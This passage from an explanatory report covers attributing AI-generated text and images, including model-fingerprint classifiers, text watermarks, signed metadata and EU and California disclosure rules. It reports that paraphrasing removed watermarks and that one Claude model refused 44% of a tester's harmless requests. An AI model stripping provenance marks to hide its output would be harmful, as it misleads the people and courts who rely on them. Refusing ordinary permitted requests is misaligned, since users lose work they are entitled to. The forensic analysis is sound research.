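Those ratios compare A with models from other families, and they shrink when the alternative is related to A. Modarres and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell two related models apart, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. Three of the pairs were a "teacher" model and the "student" distilled from it. The table gives all three of these pairs, along with three of the six Llama pairs, including the ones with the lowest and highest accuracy.

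| Pair | Accuracy, combined features | Average likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student, Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student, Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 3.5 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student, Minitron 8B | 99.6% | about 260 |

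The likelihood ratios follow from the accuracies if the classifier errs equally often in both directions. Take the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The classifier answers "3.3" for 66.4% of the texts by Llama 3.3 and for 33.6% of those by Llama 3.1, so

$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.664}{0.336} \approx 2.$$

An investigator who thought the two models equally likely before the test should now think it 66% likely that the classifier has named the right one. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is hardly enough to accuse anyone. The ratio is an average, so it may be higher for a text with a telltale phrase and is lower for a bland one.

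Attribution is more reliable with more texts from the same source. If an examiner has 25 texts and the classifier's errors are independent, the majority verdict on which of the two Llamas wrote them will be right about 95% of the time. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a classifier tends to make similar mistakes on texts about similar subjects. An account with hundreds of posts is still much easier to attribute to a model than a single essay.

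The Mistral result looks like an outlier. Layout alone distinguished the student from its teacher 99.3% of the time, so the two must lay out their answers very differently. The ratio of 260 is also based on only about six errors in 1,598 texts.

Models are even more closely related when one is adapted from the other with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. The researchers adapted a Llama and a Qwen model to mathematics problems and then varied the strength of the add-on. A stronger add-on made the adapted model easier to tell from the original. However, when the classifier had to distinguish one strength from the next, it did little better than guessing for Llama and only somewhat better for Qwen.

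### Why another study reports 97%

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, told five chat models apart (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Their design favoured a higher score than the 81% among eight families, because there were fewer candidates and the classifier learned from 10,000 answers per model instead of about 640. The classifier was also far more powerful, since they fine-tuned a language model on the task rather than fitting weights to a fixed list of features. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5%, not far above the 80.1% achieved using wording among eight models.

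The main test also took its training and test prompts from the same collection, which probably explains little of the gap. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart four smaller open models using one collection and tested them on another, accuracy was still between 88% and 99%.

Closely related models were still hard to tell apart, even with more data and a better classifier. The classifier distinguished four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

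The study also helps explain what the classifiers pick up. After the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of every answer, accuracy was still 88.9%, so much of the signal lies in *which* words a model uses. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When the researchers replaced the text with placeholders, leaving only headings, bold type and lists, accuracy was 73.1%. Accuracy was 91.8% for answers translated into Chinese, but only 58.1% for summaries. In these experiments, the researchers trained a new classifier on text altered in the same way. An examiner who doesn't know how someone altered a disputed text can't do that, and should expect lower accuracy.

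A classifier could barely tell which sampling method (the rule for choosing each next word) the same Llama model had used to produce an answer, so changing that setting seems to leave most of the fingerprint intact. Other parts of a commercial service may matter more. Modarres and colleagues caution that traces collected through a company's interface may come partly from the surrounding software, so samples from one service may not represent the same model running elsewhere.

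### New versions and distilled students

The 97.1% figure applies to models from 2024, and the method does much worse on versions it was not trained on. *Who's Behind the Text?* tested Sun's classifier on five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), training it only on the oldest of four versions from each. The classifier identified the correct family for 99.6% of new texts by those versions. Accuracy was 95.0% on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as patents, 72.0% on text from later versions, and 65.3% on unfamiliar kinds of text from later versions.

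The same work introduces ATLAS, a method that performs better. It starts with an open language model and trains a small add-on for each family, so that each adapted copy predicts that family's writing well. To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through every copy and compares the probabilities they give to each successive token (a word or part of a word). It attributes the text to the family whose copy predicts it best, and limits the influence of each token so that a few odd words don't determine the result. Accuracy was 84.3% on later model versions and 74.3% when the kind of text changed as well.

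*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes text by prediction, but without any training. The method stores samples of a candidate model's writing, finds passages similar to the text being tested, and uses the words that followed them to adjust an open model's predictions. Its accuracy in closed-set attribution averaged 84%.

Distillation complicates all these methods because a student model picks up some of its teacher's traits. Sun and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning two base models, a Llama and a Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the training and only 59.8% afterwards. *Who's Behind the Text?* tested whether ATLAS could match six distilled models to their teachers, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the options. Depending on the student, ATLAS attributed 63% to 94% of the texts to the right teacher.

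This is compatible with the finding that a classifier can often tell teacher and student apart, since a student can resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other model family and still differ from it. But if an examiner compares a text by M's student only with texts by M and unrelated models, it will probably look like M's work.

ATLAS also assigned 85% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 91% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT, although neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was among the three candidate families. The method could reject all three, and did so for about 70% of the texts by two models with no reported distillation from those families, but for almost none of the texts by Kimi or DeepSeek. Such a result could justify investigating how a model was trained, but it doesn't establish distillation. Five other models from different companies, including Grok 4.7, all came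 out closest to GPT, and a common chatbot style might produce the same result.

### Traces in images

Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, then expands into pixels. This step and others can leave faint patterns in texture and fine detail that viewers do not notice. Some attribution methods look for these patterns in the image's frequency spectrum, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. Others examine small patches, or try to separate the generator's traces from the subject of the picture. As with text, a classifier then learns which traces go with which generator.

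Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAttributionBench*, tested 13 such methods on images from 31 generators, 14 of them commercial, including Midjourney and GPT-Image-1.5. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They tested the methods on clean images and on images they had shrunk, blurred or compressed as JPEG files. They also trained each method on a single subject, such as cats, and tested it on others, such as churches and bedrooms.

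| Method | Clean | Degraded | New subjects | New subjects, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 | 90.4% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 24.2% |
| Omni-DFA | 97.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 31.5% |
| DNA-Det | 92.9% | 38.0% | 71.3% | 27.3% |
| RepMix | 90.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 49.4% |

No method did well on every test. Omni-DFA withstood compression and blurring but failed on new subjects, and DNA-Det did the reverse. Average accuracy across all methods was 36.3% after strong JPEG compression and 19.4% after heavy blurring. Halving the image's width and height usually lowered accuracy less, but it reduced PatchCraft's from 73.5% to 5.3%.

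The poor results on new subjects suggest that the classifiers had partly learned how each generator draws cats. A classifier trained on cats did relatively well on dogs and wild animals, but accuracy fell as the subjects became less similar. This is a harsh test, because an examiner would normally train on more varied images than a single subject. Still, a high score on familiar subjects is weak evidence that a classifier can identify the source of a disputed image of an unfamiliar one, such as a flooded street.

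A classifier also needs retraining when a new generator appears. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. The examiner searches a database of images from known generators for the ones most similar to the disputed image, then names the generator that made them. Adding a generator takes only one or a few sample images, and the examiner can show a court the matching images. Like any closest-match search, the method needs a similarity threshold in case the true source is not in the database.

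Another approach uses the suspected generator's own autoencoder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, pass the disputed image through it twice. If $P$ stands for one pass (compressing the image and restoring it), the two passes change the image $x$ by

$$r_1 = P(x) - x, \qquad r_2 = P(P(x)) - P(x).$$

Earlier methods reduced these changes to a single number, such as the ratio of their sizes. Wang and colleagues instead split each change into three colour channels and 16 frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and compute

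$$z = \log E(r_1) - \log E(r_2)$$

for each of the 48 combinations, where $E$ is the energy of the change in that channel and band. Images from the suspected generator tend to produce a characteristic pattern across the 48 values. With the autoencoder of the generator Stable Diffusion XL, for instance, the generator's own images gave a fairly even profile. For images from an older Stable Diffusion model, the second change was much smaller than the first in the low and middle frequencies.

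Performance here is the probability that an image from the suspected generator scores higher than an image from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With 100 reference images from the suspected generator and from each rival source, the score was almost exactly 1 on clean images and averaged 0.97 on images shared through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. Cropping lowered it more, to 0.75 when only five eighths of the width and height remained. Combining different kinds of processing also lowered it, to 0.86 after two operations in a row and 0.64 after three, which an image could easily undergo if someone crops, brightens and reposts it.

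These figures measure how well the method ranks images, not how often it would produce a false match at a particular threshold. The method also needs access to the generator's autoencoder, which a company may not publish. Some generators can share an autoencoder, and this evidence alone cannot reliably distinguish between them. A match then points to a group of generators, much as a match in bullet lead pointed to a whole melt.

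### Querying the suspected model

An examiner of a disputed text has only what its author asked the model to write, whereas an examiner who can prompt a running model can choose questions that reveal its characteristic patterns and repeat them as often as necessary.

A list of numbers can be enough to identify a model. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models are poor at imitating randomness, and each tends to pick certain numbers and follow them with certain others. A classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one list and 97.1% from four. The test was closed-set, meaning the right model was always among the 51, but random guessing would still have been right only about 2% of the time.

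Meng and colleagues describe two other methods that use more ordinary questions. LLMmap trains a classifier on answers to a range of questions, including factual and safety-related ones. "Model equality testing" sends the same requests to a service and to a trusted copy of a model, then compares the distributions of the answers. Customers can use tests like these if they suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model for the one they pay for.

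Fingerprinting queries identify the system that answered them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify fingerprints of models separately from fingerprints of generated content. Suppose a student used a homework website, and queries show that it was running model M on the day of the test. The website may have run another model when the student handed in the essay, and the student may have written the essay without using the website. An essay about the French Revolution also contains nothing like the list of numbers that identifies M so well.

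Querying can still help indirectly with a disputed text, by letting the examiner check that reference samples bought through a third-party service really come from M. If the prompt is known, the examiner can also ask every candidate model to answer it. Modarres and colleagues tried a version of this with eight models. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all the models' answers and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding, which removes what the answers have in common. Accuracy from embeddings alone rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on raw text, and from 41.9% to 59.4% on text they had paraphrased and stripped. They treat this as a diagnostic experiment because an examiner rarely has the other models' answers to the same prompt. A teacher who set an essay question could collect the models' answers to it, though the student may have typed a different prompt.

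## Watermarks and signed records added by the developer

Developers add watermarks and signed records on purpose, whereas an examiner has to estimate a model's fingerprint from samples. These added marks can make chance matches far rarer than any fingerprint classifier can.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A watermark biases the draw in a way that only someone with a secret key can reconstruct. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known scheme, often called KGW, which works as follows:

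1. The program combines the secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a fixed share $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
3. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, which makes those tokens somewhat likelier.
4. The model draws a token, and the program makes a new split for the next one.

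Readers notice nothing, because the green list keeps changing and consists of ordinary words. The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes each split and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, each token has a probability of about $\gamma$ of being green, so if $g$ of $T$ tokens are green, the excess is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce on average.

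### A worked example with 200 tokens

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step and the disputed text has 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Unmarked text of that length should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. The detector finds 130, so

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{7.07} = 4.24.$$

The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would contain at least 130 green tokens. The usual normal approximation gives about 1 in 90,000. The exact figure, the probability of at least 130 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin, is about 1 in 75,000, so the approximation overstates the evidence against the accused. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors based on z-scores produce more false positives than theory predicts.

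Even the coin-toss calculation assumes that the tokens' colours are independent. If a song repeats a line four times, the colours can repeat too, so a chance match with the watermark can be counted four times. A tester can check the calculation by running the detector on unmarked texts, but confirming with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 75,000 would take about 225,000 texts with no false positives.

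The p-value is not the probability that the text is unmarked, because that also depends on the base rate.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* counts a z-score above 4 as a detection, which gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 33,000. The false negative rate can't be set in the same way because, as *BiMark* (2025) points out, it depends on the text's entropy, which is how uncertain the next token is. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model will write "Paris" whether that token is on the watermark's green list or its red list.

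If the model has a real choice at half of the 200 positions and picks a green token at 80% of those, the text will contain 130 green tokens on average. If only 30% of the positions offer a choice, as they might in a legal form or a computer program, the average falls to 118 and the z-score to 2.5, which is too low to count as a detection. Such a text would need about 500 tokens for its average z-score to reach 4.

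In the first case, about half of the marked texts would reach 130, so the likelihood ratio for a count that high is about 0.5 × 75,000, or nearly 38,000. The classifier that compared eight model families gave a ratio of about 31. However, the larger ratio applies only when the alternative is text whose wording is unrelated to the key.

### How SynthID-Text differs

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google, picks each token through a tournament among possible next tokens, without changing the logits. In a small version, the model draws eight candidates from its ordinary probabilities, and the same token may appear more than once. The program uses the key and the last few tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for each of three rounds. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher number for that round wins, and ties are settled at random. The model writes the token that wins the final. To detect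 the mark, a program recomputes these numbers for the tokens in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that SynthID-Text leaves out the watermark whenever a run of preceding tokens repeats an earlier one.

Anthropic adds a version of SynthID-Text to models released after August 2, 2026, but has not disclosed its settings. Desyatirikov, who had no access to the company's detector, tested for the watermark by asking Claude to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. If the text has a keyed watermark, the choice of fruit should vary consistently with the digits. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. An experiment on an open model suggested that the test may miss the watermark if the watermarking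 program also counts runs of tokens that appeared in the prompt. In that case, digits that the model copies from the prompt produce no mark after them, even though the watermark is active elsewhere.

A redesigned test found a strong shift in Fable's choices and little in two Claude models that were then unmarked. Desyatirikov still classed the result as inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, and an unmarked open model showed a shift just as large. When Anthropic later began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes the watermark a more likely explanation. Even so, outsiders without the key should not take a statistical oddity as proof of a watermark, or a failed search as proof that there is none.

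On September 23, Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as having no text watermark, but by November 8 it listed both as having one. The absence of a watermark is therefore evidence against Haiku only if the examiner knows when Haiku would have written the text.

### How signed metadata works and how it is lost

Images, recordings and documents can also carry a signed record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The program that creates a file writes down what made it and when. It adds a hash, which is a short code computed from the content, and signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the content or the record, the check fails.

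For practical purposes, a valid signature cannot arise by chance, so there is no p-value to calculate. The record can also include the exact model version, which fingerprints rarely identify reliably.

A signed record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, some websites discard metadata when they process an upload, and text pasted into an email has no place to store it. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, C2PA acknowledges that its standard makes tampering evident but doesn't make the record impossible to remove. A developer can store a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again using an invisible watermark or a compact summary of the picture's appearance. The match between picture and record is then only as reliable as that watermark or summary.

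A valid signed record shows that someone with the signing key signed the file. How strongly this supports the claim that the model made the picture depends on how well the developer guards the key and which files its software will sign. A missing record is almost no evidence about where a picture came from.

### Three statements that a detected mark may seem to prove

A report that a watermark detector "identified" a text as Claude's could mean any of the following:

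- The mark is present in the text.
- The system that uses the key produced the text.
- No other system, and no person, produced any of it.

The p-value concerns only the presence of the mark. To conclude that the system with the key produced the text, an examiner also has to rule out other sources of the mark, including forgery and another model trained on marked text. Several products may also share one mark, because a company that builds on another firm's model can rely on that firm's watermark. If a developer uses the same key for all its models, the mark identifies the developer but not the model.

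Text with a genuine mark can also contain work from other sources. Suppose a marked model wrote 400 tokens of a 600-token essay and a student wrote the other 200. At the rates in the worked example, the essay would contain about 360 green tokens, for a z-score of 4.9, so the detector would flag it. Similarly, if Claude translates a story that a person or another model wrote, the translation may carry Claude's mark from start to finish.

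### How a mark passes into another model

A model can acquire a watermark by learning from marked text. In KGW, the key gives each preceding token a fixed green list, so a large collection of marked text contains slightly more green tokens after each common word than unmarked text would. A student model trained to predict that text learns these preferences, and its own writing also contains more green tokens than expected, even though its developer never had the key. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) is named after this effect. Developers can also use the effect deliberately, and Desyatirikov cites earlier work in which models learned a watermark through distillation.

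The inherited mark may be faint. Suppose 53% of the student's tokens are green, compared with 50% in unmarked text. A 200-token answer would contain 106 green tokens on average, a z-score of only 0.85, and would almost never trigger the detector. But 20,000 tokens of the student's output would contain about 10,600, a z-score of 8.5. A faint mark could be good evidence of how someone trained a model if its output is available in bulk, and would rarely lead to a false accusation over one short essay. With a stronger inherited mark or a book-length text, the detector could easily attribute the student's work to the teacher.

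A model can inherit a watermark only from outputs that already carried it, so inheritance can't settle every dispute about distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Anthropic says its new models carry the mark only from August. Training can also weaken or remove a teacher's mark, so the absence of one would not clear a developer of copying.

### A July 2026 study of watermarks as evidence

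Tamim and Khan (2026) concluded in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that watermark detection would not meet the standards of a US court. They tested KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram, which keeps the same green list throughout. For each method, they generated 30 marked texts, ran the detector, and then had a small language model paraphrase every text up to 15 times.

| Method | Unaltered marked texts missed | Marks removed by paraphrasing | Original texts behind the removals |
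|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | At most 9 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | At most 5 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 | At most 6 |

Tamim and Khan write that watermarks "fail before any attack", but they also cite WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark in which SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 99.8% on unaltered text. They do not explain the gap between 99.8% and 20%.

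Length probably accounts for much of it, because their texts were only 50 tokens long, a limitation they acknowledge. With half of the vocabulary green, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens to pass KGW's threshold. At the 65% rate in the worked example, it would contain 32 or 33, so the test should miss many texts this short. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the test would miss a 1,000-word essay.

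The SynthID-Text result also depends on an odd choice of threshold. The threshold was 0.5, about where unmarked text should score, and the detector returned "uncertain" for any score within 0.03 of it. All 24 of the missed texts fell in this band. The scores ran only from 0.487 to 0.558, so moving the threshold by 10%, or 0.05, was bound to carry it past most of them. This explains why the move reversed 93.6% of the verdicts, which Tamim and Khan take as a sign of instability.

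The "100 of 100" removals are weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would be. KGW's detector had caught only nine of the original texts, so all 100 removals come from repeated paraphrases of at most nine texts. If no watermark survived in 100 independent trials, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% survive, but with nine trials we could only be confident that fewer than about 28% do. Tamim and Khan's second run added no evidence because it used the same random seed as the first and produced identical output.

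Their false positives deserve more attention than the headline figures. The SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 unmarked controls (5.4%), which were human texts that a model had paraphrased. The other two detectors flagged none of 237. That is consistent with a false positive rate of 1 in 33,000, but also with 1 in 100, which would be far too high to support an accusation.

The study tested the version of SynthID-Text in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, rather than Google's own system, and Tamim and Khan say that they "cannot speak to how the production version would perform". KGW's detector found no mark in 70% of the marked texts and in all of the unmarked controls. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is therefore about 0.7, so failing to find a mark in a short message is very weak evidence that the message is unmarked.

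### What the EU code requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company can comply. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the code, the requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance.

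For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt. The code sets this limit because current methods can mark a 200-token text with "at least a basic level of reliability". Tamim and Khan's texts were 50 tokens long, a quarter of that length.

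Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. They may restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as police, journalists and researchers, because its results may be misleading. Every result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the content, which would help an examiner prove later what result the detector gave for a particular file.

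The code gives less weight to fingerprints. A company may add a detector for these unintended traces, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

The code requires signatories to measure how accurate their detectors are, where possible on data they did not use in development, and to report results for content of different lengths and kinds. They must also test how well marks withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attack. The code sets no maximum error rate and does not say whether signatories must publish their error rates. Companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they have to hand over their compliance documents only when a regulator gives a reason for requesting them.

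A company's required tests must include content without its mark, but that content only "possibly" includes output from other AI systems. A detector could therefore pass after being tested against human writing alone, without anyone checking how often it attributes a rival's text to the company.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but it does not cover text. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must also offer a free public tool that shows whether their own system made or altered a file.

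The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start of these duties from January to August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users any provenance records that meet common standards, and bars them from knowingly stripping those records where this is technically feasible. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders must offer similar disclosures on devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028.

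The state has since amended both laws. SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), which took effect on September 30, 2026, extends the duties to smaller providers and renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for the provider's own marks and cannot tell whether an unmarked picture is AI-generated. A companion act, AB 2713 (GovBuddy, 2026), extends the platforms' duties to records "otherwise associated with" a file, which seems to include records stored elsewhere.

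| | EU code | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Usually signed metadata and a watermark | Hidden disclosure |
| Plain text | Watermark, from 200 tokens | No duty |
| Version of the model or system | Optional | Required for the system |
| Measuring error rates | Required, with no maximum | Not required |
| Publishing error rates | Not required | Not required |

California's version requirement could help attribute a picture to a particular system, but the law only requires providers to collect feedback on how well their tools work, not to count errors. Signatories to the EU code must give independent researchers free access to their detectors with no limit on requests. A university could therefore run several hundred thousand unmarked texts, including texts by rival models, through a detector and publish the false positive rate.

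## Which other sources the evidence must rule out

Fingerprint classifiers, like watermark detectors, need to be tested on text from other models as well as human writing. How strongly a text's features suggest that model M wrote it depends on who else could have written it, so anyone making that claim has to name the alternatives before the evidence can be assessed.

### One text, three likelihood ratios

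Suppose someone claims that M wrote a news article with hedged assertions throughout, spaces around its dashes and a quotation at the end. The detectors that Desai and colleagues tested treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose in general, and spaced dashes and closing quotations as signs of Claude. The percentages below are invented.

| Share of articles with the feature | M | Journalists | Model from another family | Fine-tuned copy of M |
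|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertions | 80% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Spaced dashes | 60% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Closing quotation | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 0.12% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio for M | | 200 | 15 | 1.2 |

The article is the same in every column, and so is the 24% on top of the fraction. Only the bottom changes. Hedging makes the ratio 20 times larger when the alternative is a journalist and adds nothing when it is another AI model. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* makes a similar point about pictures: detection relies on traces that generated images share, and attribution on traces that differ between generators. (Real features are seldom independent, so an examiner should count how often they occur together rather than multiply.)

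Accusers usually want to rule out every other source at once. The bottom of the fraction is then a weighted average over the alternatives:

$$P(E \mid \text{not } M) = \sum_i w_i \, P(E \mid S_i),$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $w_i$ is the probability that source $S_i$ wrote the article if M did not. With weights of 50% for journalists, 45% for the other family and 5% for the fine-tuned copy, the ratio is about 13. The copy has only a twentieth of the weight but contributes more than half of the total. If it gets half of the weight and the others a quarter each, the ratio drops to 2.3.

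These weights describe the relevant population and have to come from the facts of the case. A model released after the article appeared gets no weight. If a newspaper's staff used a fine-tuned copy of M, that copy should get a lot of weight. In a dispute over which of two companies' chatbots answered a customer, human writers may not belong in the population. The examiner should settle the alternatives before seeing the result, as in forensic voice comparison, which has explicit rules for stating the competing claims. Otherwise the examiner could too easily choose the alternative that gives the largest ratio.

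### When the true source is not on the list

A closed-set classifier divides all the probability among its candidates, even when none of them is the source. For example, if a text scores 2 for model A and 0 for models B and C, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives A 79%. If another text fits all three models far worse, with scores of −6, −8 and −8, A still gets 79%, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

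The classifier in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* has no category for photographs. When the researchers gave it a real photograph and a plain grey image, it had to assign each one to a generator.

Open-set methods can refuse to answer, most simply when the top probability falls below a threshold. The same researchers trained a classifier on 17 of 27 image generators and tested whether it would reject images from the other 10, repeating this with five random splits. They set the threshold so that 95% of images from the known generators passed. The rejection rates for generators missing from the training list varied enormously:

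| Generator missing from the list | Images rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Similarity between related models explains some of the failures. SDXL Juggernaut is a fine-tuned version of SDXL, and the list included Midjourney 7 but not Midjourney 6. But the classifier also attributed 97% of DALL·E 3's images to other generators, even though the researchers treat DALL·E 3 as a family of its own. An examiner therefore can't assume that only images from close relatives of the listed generators will be misattributed.

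*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) distinguishes three errors. Misidentification means naming the wrong source from the list of candidates, false rejection means naming no source for an item whose source is on the list, and false acceptance means naming a source for an item whose true source is not on it.

A common summary score is the open-set classification rate, which *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) defines as the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of items from known sources that the method attributes correctly against the share of items from unknown sources that it wrongly accepts. Both shares rise as the threshold is loosened, and a perfect method scores 1. The image classifier averaged 0.875, but that score averages over thresholds that nobody would use for an accusation,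 and it doesn't reveal the 3% for DALL·E 3.

The threshold also depends on what the designers want. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark for attributing long texts, sets each method's threshold to best balance attribution against rejection. Refusing to name a source counts as a miss if the source is known and as a success if it is not. A stricter threshold makes more sense for an accusation because a false acceptance, unlike a false rejection, blames an innocent source.

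Some methods can reject unlisted sources at only one level. The image method in *DNA* (2026) first picks a model family or rejects the image, and then has to choose a listed model within that family. If the image came from a private fine-tuned version of a listed model, the method could identify the family correctly and still name the wrong model.

### Whether a source can be identified in principle

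In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) asked under what conditions an unlimited supply of outputs would be enough to identify the model that produced them. They used a 1967 definition of identification, in which an investigator sees outputs one at a time, eventually including every output the model can produce. The investigator succeeds if, after some point, they always name the right model.

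| Candidates | Each model is a set of possible outputs | Each model also has probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | Always identifiable | Not always identifiable |
| Infinite list | Not always identifiable | Not always identifiable |

An example shows why infinite lists cause trouble. One model can write any string of x's, and for every number $k$ there is another model that writes only strings of up to $k$ x's. If the longest string so far has 50 x's, both the unlimited model and the model with a limit of 50 fit the data. However much data is collected, some limited model will still fit it. Cebrian and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning, since someone could in principle train a copy that produces exactly the texts observed so far.

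If there are finitely many candidate output sets, the investigator will eventually see enough outputs to tell them apart. This can fail when the candidates also differ in their probabilities. Cebrian and colleagues constructed two models that produce the same strings at different frequencies. One produces an odd-length string half the time, and the other five sixths of the time. The definition allows an adversary to show the investigator each string once, in order of length, so the investigator learns nothing about the frequencies.

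An investigator who collected 100 outputs at random could tell these two models apart by counting how many have odd lengths, with an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal such differences, but they also describe attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". For a finite list, that conclusion holds only if the investigator ignores the frequencies that most attribution methods use.

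Their estimate of the number of candidates is more relevant in practice. Let $C$ be the number of closed models, $O$ the number of open ones and $D$ the number of public datasets. If someone could fine-tune each open model on any one dataset, the number of possible models is

$$N = C + O(1 + D).$$

Their data covered 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. If 300 of those models were open, $N$ would be about 34,000. They found that the count had roughly quadrupled every year since 2019, doubling about every six months. Allowing combinations of two datasets shortened the doubling time to about 4.3 months (0.36 years).

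Most of these combinations may never have existed, so 34,000 may overstate the number of possible sources. But the formula leaves out private datasets, and *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* reports that model-sharing sites already host hundreds of thousands of distinct versions. In a particular case, the total matters less than how many versions closely resemble M. Fine-tuned copies of M are the most likely to resemble it.

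### Tests whose errors shrink as the text gets longer

Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*, offer a more hopeful result. Their tests are "zero-shot", meaning that they need no training on labelled examples. They measure how surprising model A finds a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\ell_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_A(y_n \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}).$$

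If model A generated the text, the text's average surprise under A, $\ell_A$, should be close to $h_A$, the average surprise expected for text A generates. The test attributes the text to A if $|\ell_A - h_A|$ is below a chosen limit. Another version compares a list of models and attributes the text to the group containing the model under which the text has the lowest surprise.

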